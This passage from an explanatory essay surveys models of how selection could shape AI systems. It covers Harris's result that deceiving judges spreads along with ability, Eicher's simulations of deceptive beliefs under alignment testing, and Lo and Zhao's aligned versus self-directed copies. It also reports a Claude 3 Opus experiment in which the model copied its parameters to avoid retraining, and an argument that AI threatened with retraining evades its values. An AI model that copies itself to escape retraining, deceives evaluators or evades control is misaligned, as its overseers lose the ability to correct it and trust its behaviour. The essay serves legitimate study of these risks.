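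Industry has not reached that point, though some of the conditions for it exist. Agents in the Hugging Face attack passed notes to newer agents. Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of heredity, so behaviour can spread even when nobody copies a model. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus faced retraining that conflicted with its values. In one setting, when it had the chance to copy its own parameters to another computer, it tried to do so 35 to 80 per cent of the time. A self-sustaining population would need much more than a successful escape, including computers, electricity and a way to pay for them.

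### Substrate-needs convergence

Some writers think no amount of supervision could hold off selection for ever. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts instrumental convergence, which works through a system's own goals, with "substrate-needs convergence", in which external selection favours whatever helps machine components persist and multiply, regardless of anyone's goals. Supporters of the theory argue that even a well-meaning AI would have effects it didn't foresee. Some of these would help machinery spread, and over time they would override the original goals and make the world unfit for living things. They conclude that the only safe course is not to build AI that is generally more capable than people.

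The argument depends on the premise that keeping such a system on course always takes more control than any system can have. Critics reply that computers already copy software perfectly countless times a day, and that engineers run complicated systems with low failure rates. Supporters answer that components would vary even without copying errors, because they learn in different surroundings and affect one another.

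This is a fair answer about variation, but it doesn't establish the premise. In the 5 per cent example, retraining overcame the variant's advantage even though it missed 95 of every 100 copies. For selection to prevail whatever the controls, some variants would have to disable them. Supporters regard these variants as the most important, but have not shown that they must appear, or how soon. One sympathetic reader notes that if the process took long enough, people might accept it.

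Another objection is that the same reasoning implies that humanity is doomed even without AI, because people can't foresee everything their inventions will do either. Supporters reply that people always need to stay compatible with the living world because they depend on it, while self-sufficient machines would not. Present AI systems need people to make chips, supply power and repair data centres, so the theory concerns a later stage of development.

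### AIs that design their successors

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized Hendrycks's argument when it was published for being purely verbal and called for a formal model. Researchers produced several in 2026.

In Harris's model (*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, 2026), each program determines what its successors are like, and people determine the successors' fitness, which is how much computing power they get. Genetic mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, whereas an AI might design a successor with little in common with itself. Harris therefore represents evolution as an endlessly branching tree of programs, in which no lineage returns to an earlier program.

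Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. A lineage's long-run success depends on its average growth over many generations, so a program can lose to a less fit one whose descendants are fitter. If one program's line triples in the first round and then stays the same size, while another's grows by half every round, the second line is larger after three rounds and eventually makes up almost the whole population.

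Harris then also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only copies itself. Good designs can then never be lost, and nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness that any line of descent can reach. A company that stores its old models and keeps running the best of them does something loosely similar.

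The result most relevant to alignment concerns programs that gain computing power both through ability and by deceiving the people who judge them. If ability can earn up to 10 points and deception up to 4, an honest program with the highest ability gets 10. A less able program with 8 points for ability and 4 for deception gets 12, and a program with the maximum for each gets 14. The population converges on programs that get 14. Deception spreads along with ability, so a rise in real usefulness would not be evidence that the judges were assessing the programs accurately.

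This result requires that the two scores simply add together, that deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing capable successors, and that deception raises a program's score. If judges caught deception often enough that it lowered the score, then by the same theorem the population would evolve towards as little deception as it could reach. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks, which would remove the incentive to fool people but not the incentive for reward hacking. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a program, so replacing human judges with automatic ones may only shift the deception from people to programs.

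High average fitness is not enough if one program can cause a catastrophe. If 99.999 per cent of a million programs were close to the ideal, the other ten could still be dangerous. Harris accepts this, and also that the model leaves out communication, alliances and the merging of code. Real agents already communicate, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The assumption that people allocate the computing power fits today's industry better, since AI systems help design their successors but don't decide how many computers those successors get.

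### Alignment tests as selection pressure

Companies rely heavily on test scores when they decide which models to release. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models what this does over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". A belief has a test value, which is how much it improves the model's score on an alignment test, and a true value, which is the good or harm it does in the world. Models with higher scores contribute more to the next generation. A belief is deceptive if it improves the score but does harm. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is:

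share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

Here ρ is the correlation between test value and true value. The share is 25 per cent if the test is uninformative, about 10 per cent if ρ is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect.

Selection worsened the effects of a poor test. When the test was uninformative, deceptive beliefs made up about 35 per cent of the total by the end, averaged over 50 runs. Selecting more strongly for high scores made populations settle sooner, but the deceptive share still ended between 19 and 21 per cent in all the runs that varied only the strength of selection. A company that responds to bad behaviour by requiring higher scores on the same test could therefore expect little benefit.

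Eicher next drew beliefs from three groups, including a harmful group that passed the test as well as the beneficial one. When this harmful group supplied 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second also counts beliefs from the other groups that pass the test and do harm. Once the harmful group supplied 30 per cent, the average model did no net good.

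In the fullest version, models mutated and the tests could change. Deception fell significantly, without a loss in test scores, only when Eicher combined mutation, tests that adapted to the population, and evaluators who became better at recognising true value. The percentages don't transfer to real models, whose dispositions can't be swapped in and out as separate items. As real models learn to recognise a test, the correlation between their behaviour in it and elsewhere is also likely to fall, and evaluators would have to improve just to prevent that.

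### Rewards for systems that help people

Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people at some disadvantage to themselves. In their model, an aligned copy uses part of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed copy uses everything to multiply. Making humanity richer doesn't by itself give aligned systems an advantage, because richer people can support every AI, including those that did nothing for them.

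Alignment gives AI systems an advantage when many copies fail together. Copies of one model have the same parameters and often the same infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If people prefer to restore the systems that helped them, aligned systems are more likely to be restored after a shared failure.

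For example, a self-directed copy might leave 2 copies in a normal round and an aligned copy 1.5. In every tenth round, all copies fail and people restore only the aligned ones. Over ten rounds, an entirely self-directed lineage dies out and an entirely aligned one grows 38-fold. The fastest-growing lineage, in which each copy has a 40 per cent chance of being aligned, grows 79-fold. Selection therefore favours some alignment, but most copies in the favoured lineage are self-directed.

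These figures assume that people can tell the two kinds apart. If some rewards reach self-directed systems, this leakage weakens the incentive for alignment. If people mistakenly restore 10 per cent of the self-directed copies, the share of aligned copies that selection favours drops from 40 to 30 per cent. With 20 per cent leakage it drops to 17.5 per cent, and above about 31 per cent leakage, selection favours having no aligned copies. An AI that can restore itself weakens the incentive in much the same way, because it can be restored without being aligned.

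Lo and Zhao compare the condition for full alignment to Hamilton's rule in biology. A gene for helping relatives can spread if rB ≥ c, where B is the benefit to the relative, c is the reproduction the helper gives up and r is how closely they are related. In the AI version, B is the reward from people, c is the copying that an aligned system gives up, and r is replaced by how accurately people target rewards at aligned systems. Accuracy can be thought of as an aligned system's chance of a reward minus a self-directed system's chance. If an aligned system gives up half a copy and the reward is worth one copy, accuracy must be at least 0.5. Rewarding 90 per cent of aligned systems and 50 per cent of self-directed ones gives an accuracy of 0.4, which is too low. Rewarding only 20 per cent of self-directed systems raises it to 0.7, which meets the condition.

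The condition may stop holding. AI systems can devote resources to restoring themselves, and as their population grows, each gets less of the limited human help. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Selection can favour too little alignment for people to survive. But if AI can't recover without people, human decline also weakens AI, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions this keeps the human population from falling to zero.

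Penalties have similar shortcomings. Weak penalties leave self-direction advantageous, and very strong ones, if evaluation is imperfect, increase the advantage of looking compliant or evading control. When people lift the restrictions, the alignment that depended on them gradually disappears. Every method of limiting a single system has this problem, because a limit that reduces copying will become rarer unless something continues to reward it.

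The nearest equivalent to restoration in today's industry is a company's decision to repair, keep or withdraw a model. Companies have commercial reasons to keep the models that earn the most. Keeping those models is accurate targeting if customers pay for what benefits people in general, but leakage if they pay for flattery or for help in harming others.

### Learning from what people reward

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply similar mathematics to an agent that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. In their main example, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of rounds and the rule in 20 per cent. All copies face the same situation, and those that choose wrongly leave no copies. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but a lineage that does so dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. The fastest-growing lineage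 chooses the task 80 per cent of the time, although each copy is then right only 68 per cent of the time.

Selection therefore reproduces the standards that people enforce, which may not be the ones they claim to hold. The favoured agent breaks a rule as often as people reward breaking it, whether that is one case in five or never. Giving the agent fixed weights for the task and the rule works less well, because the agent then breaks the rule whenever the task is valuable enough, as the route planner does with its fixed penalty.

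The alternative is an agent that counts what its environment has rewarded and chooses actions in the same proportions. Brennan and colleagues call this socialisation when people supply the rewards. Later training can undo it. Suppose people rewarded an agent for following a rule in 90 of its first 100 cases, and its developer then trains it where only the task is rewarded. After 80 such cases, it follows the rule only half the time. An agent that started with 1,000 cases in the same ratio would need 800 to reach that point. But the first agent's violations would already have risen from 10 to 25 per cent after 20 cases, so experience protects better against a complete reversal than against occasional harm.

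A built-in prohibition can't weaken in this way, but it also can't correct itself if it was a mistake. Brennan and colleagues favour prohibitions when a single violation could end a system's use. They tested their ideas only on small neural networks, and real companies rarely delete every copy that made one wrong choice, so the exact percentages mean little for language models. The warning about training is easier to apply, because many AI agents learn partly in settings that reward only finished tasks, and the model predicts that time spent there weakens whatever people taught them elsewhere.

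### Moral norms from convergent evolution

A more hopeful idea is that selection could lead AI systems to something like human morality. Sharks and dolphins independently evolved streamlined bodies because both move through water. Sekatskaya suggests that any intelligent social beings who must cooperate to survive might arrive at similar norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group. AI systems could also inherit a moral sense from human writing and from training, and keep it because cooperation benefits them.

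Lions are a difficult case for this argument because they live in groups, yet males still kill cubs. A rule that protects the group also doesn't protect outsiders, so people would have to count as members to benefit from it. Sekatskaya accepts that the norms would last only while cooperation benefited both sides, which is close to Lo and Zhao's condition that AI must continue to depend on people.

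An AI that could rewrite itself might delete its moral sense once it no longer needed people. Sekatskaya answers with a thought experiment about a pill that would stop us caring about babies. Most of us would refuse it even for a reward, because we judge the offer by the values we have now. An AI that identified with its moral sense could refuse to delete it for the same reason. Sekatskaya thinks this requires AI systems to be free agents with legal rights, because if people threaten a system with retraining, it will treat their values as rules to evade. AI systems have no such rights today, and companies retrain models whenever they choose.

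The thought experiment shows why an agent might keep good values, but an agent with bad values would have the same reason to keep those. The thought experiment also involves only one agent at a time. If 99 out of 100 AI systems refused the pill, and the other took it and copied itself 5 per cent faster without a conscience, the refusers would be a minority after 95 rounds of copying unless they or people could stop it.
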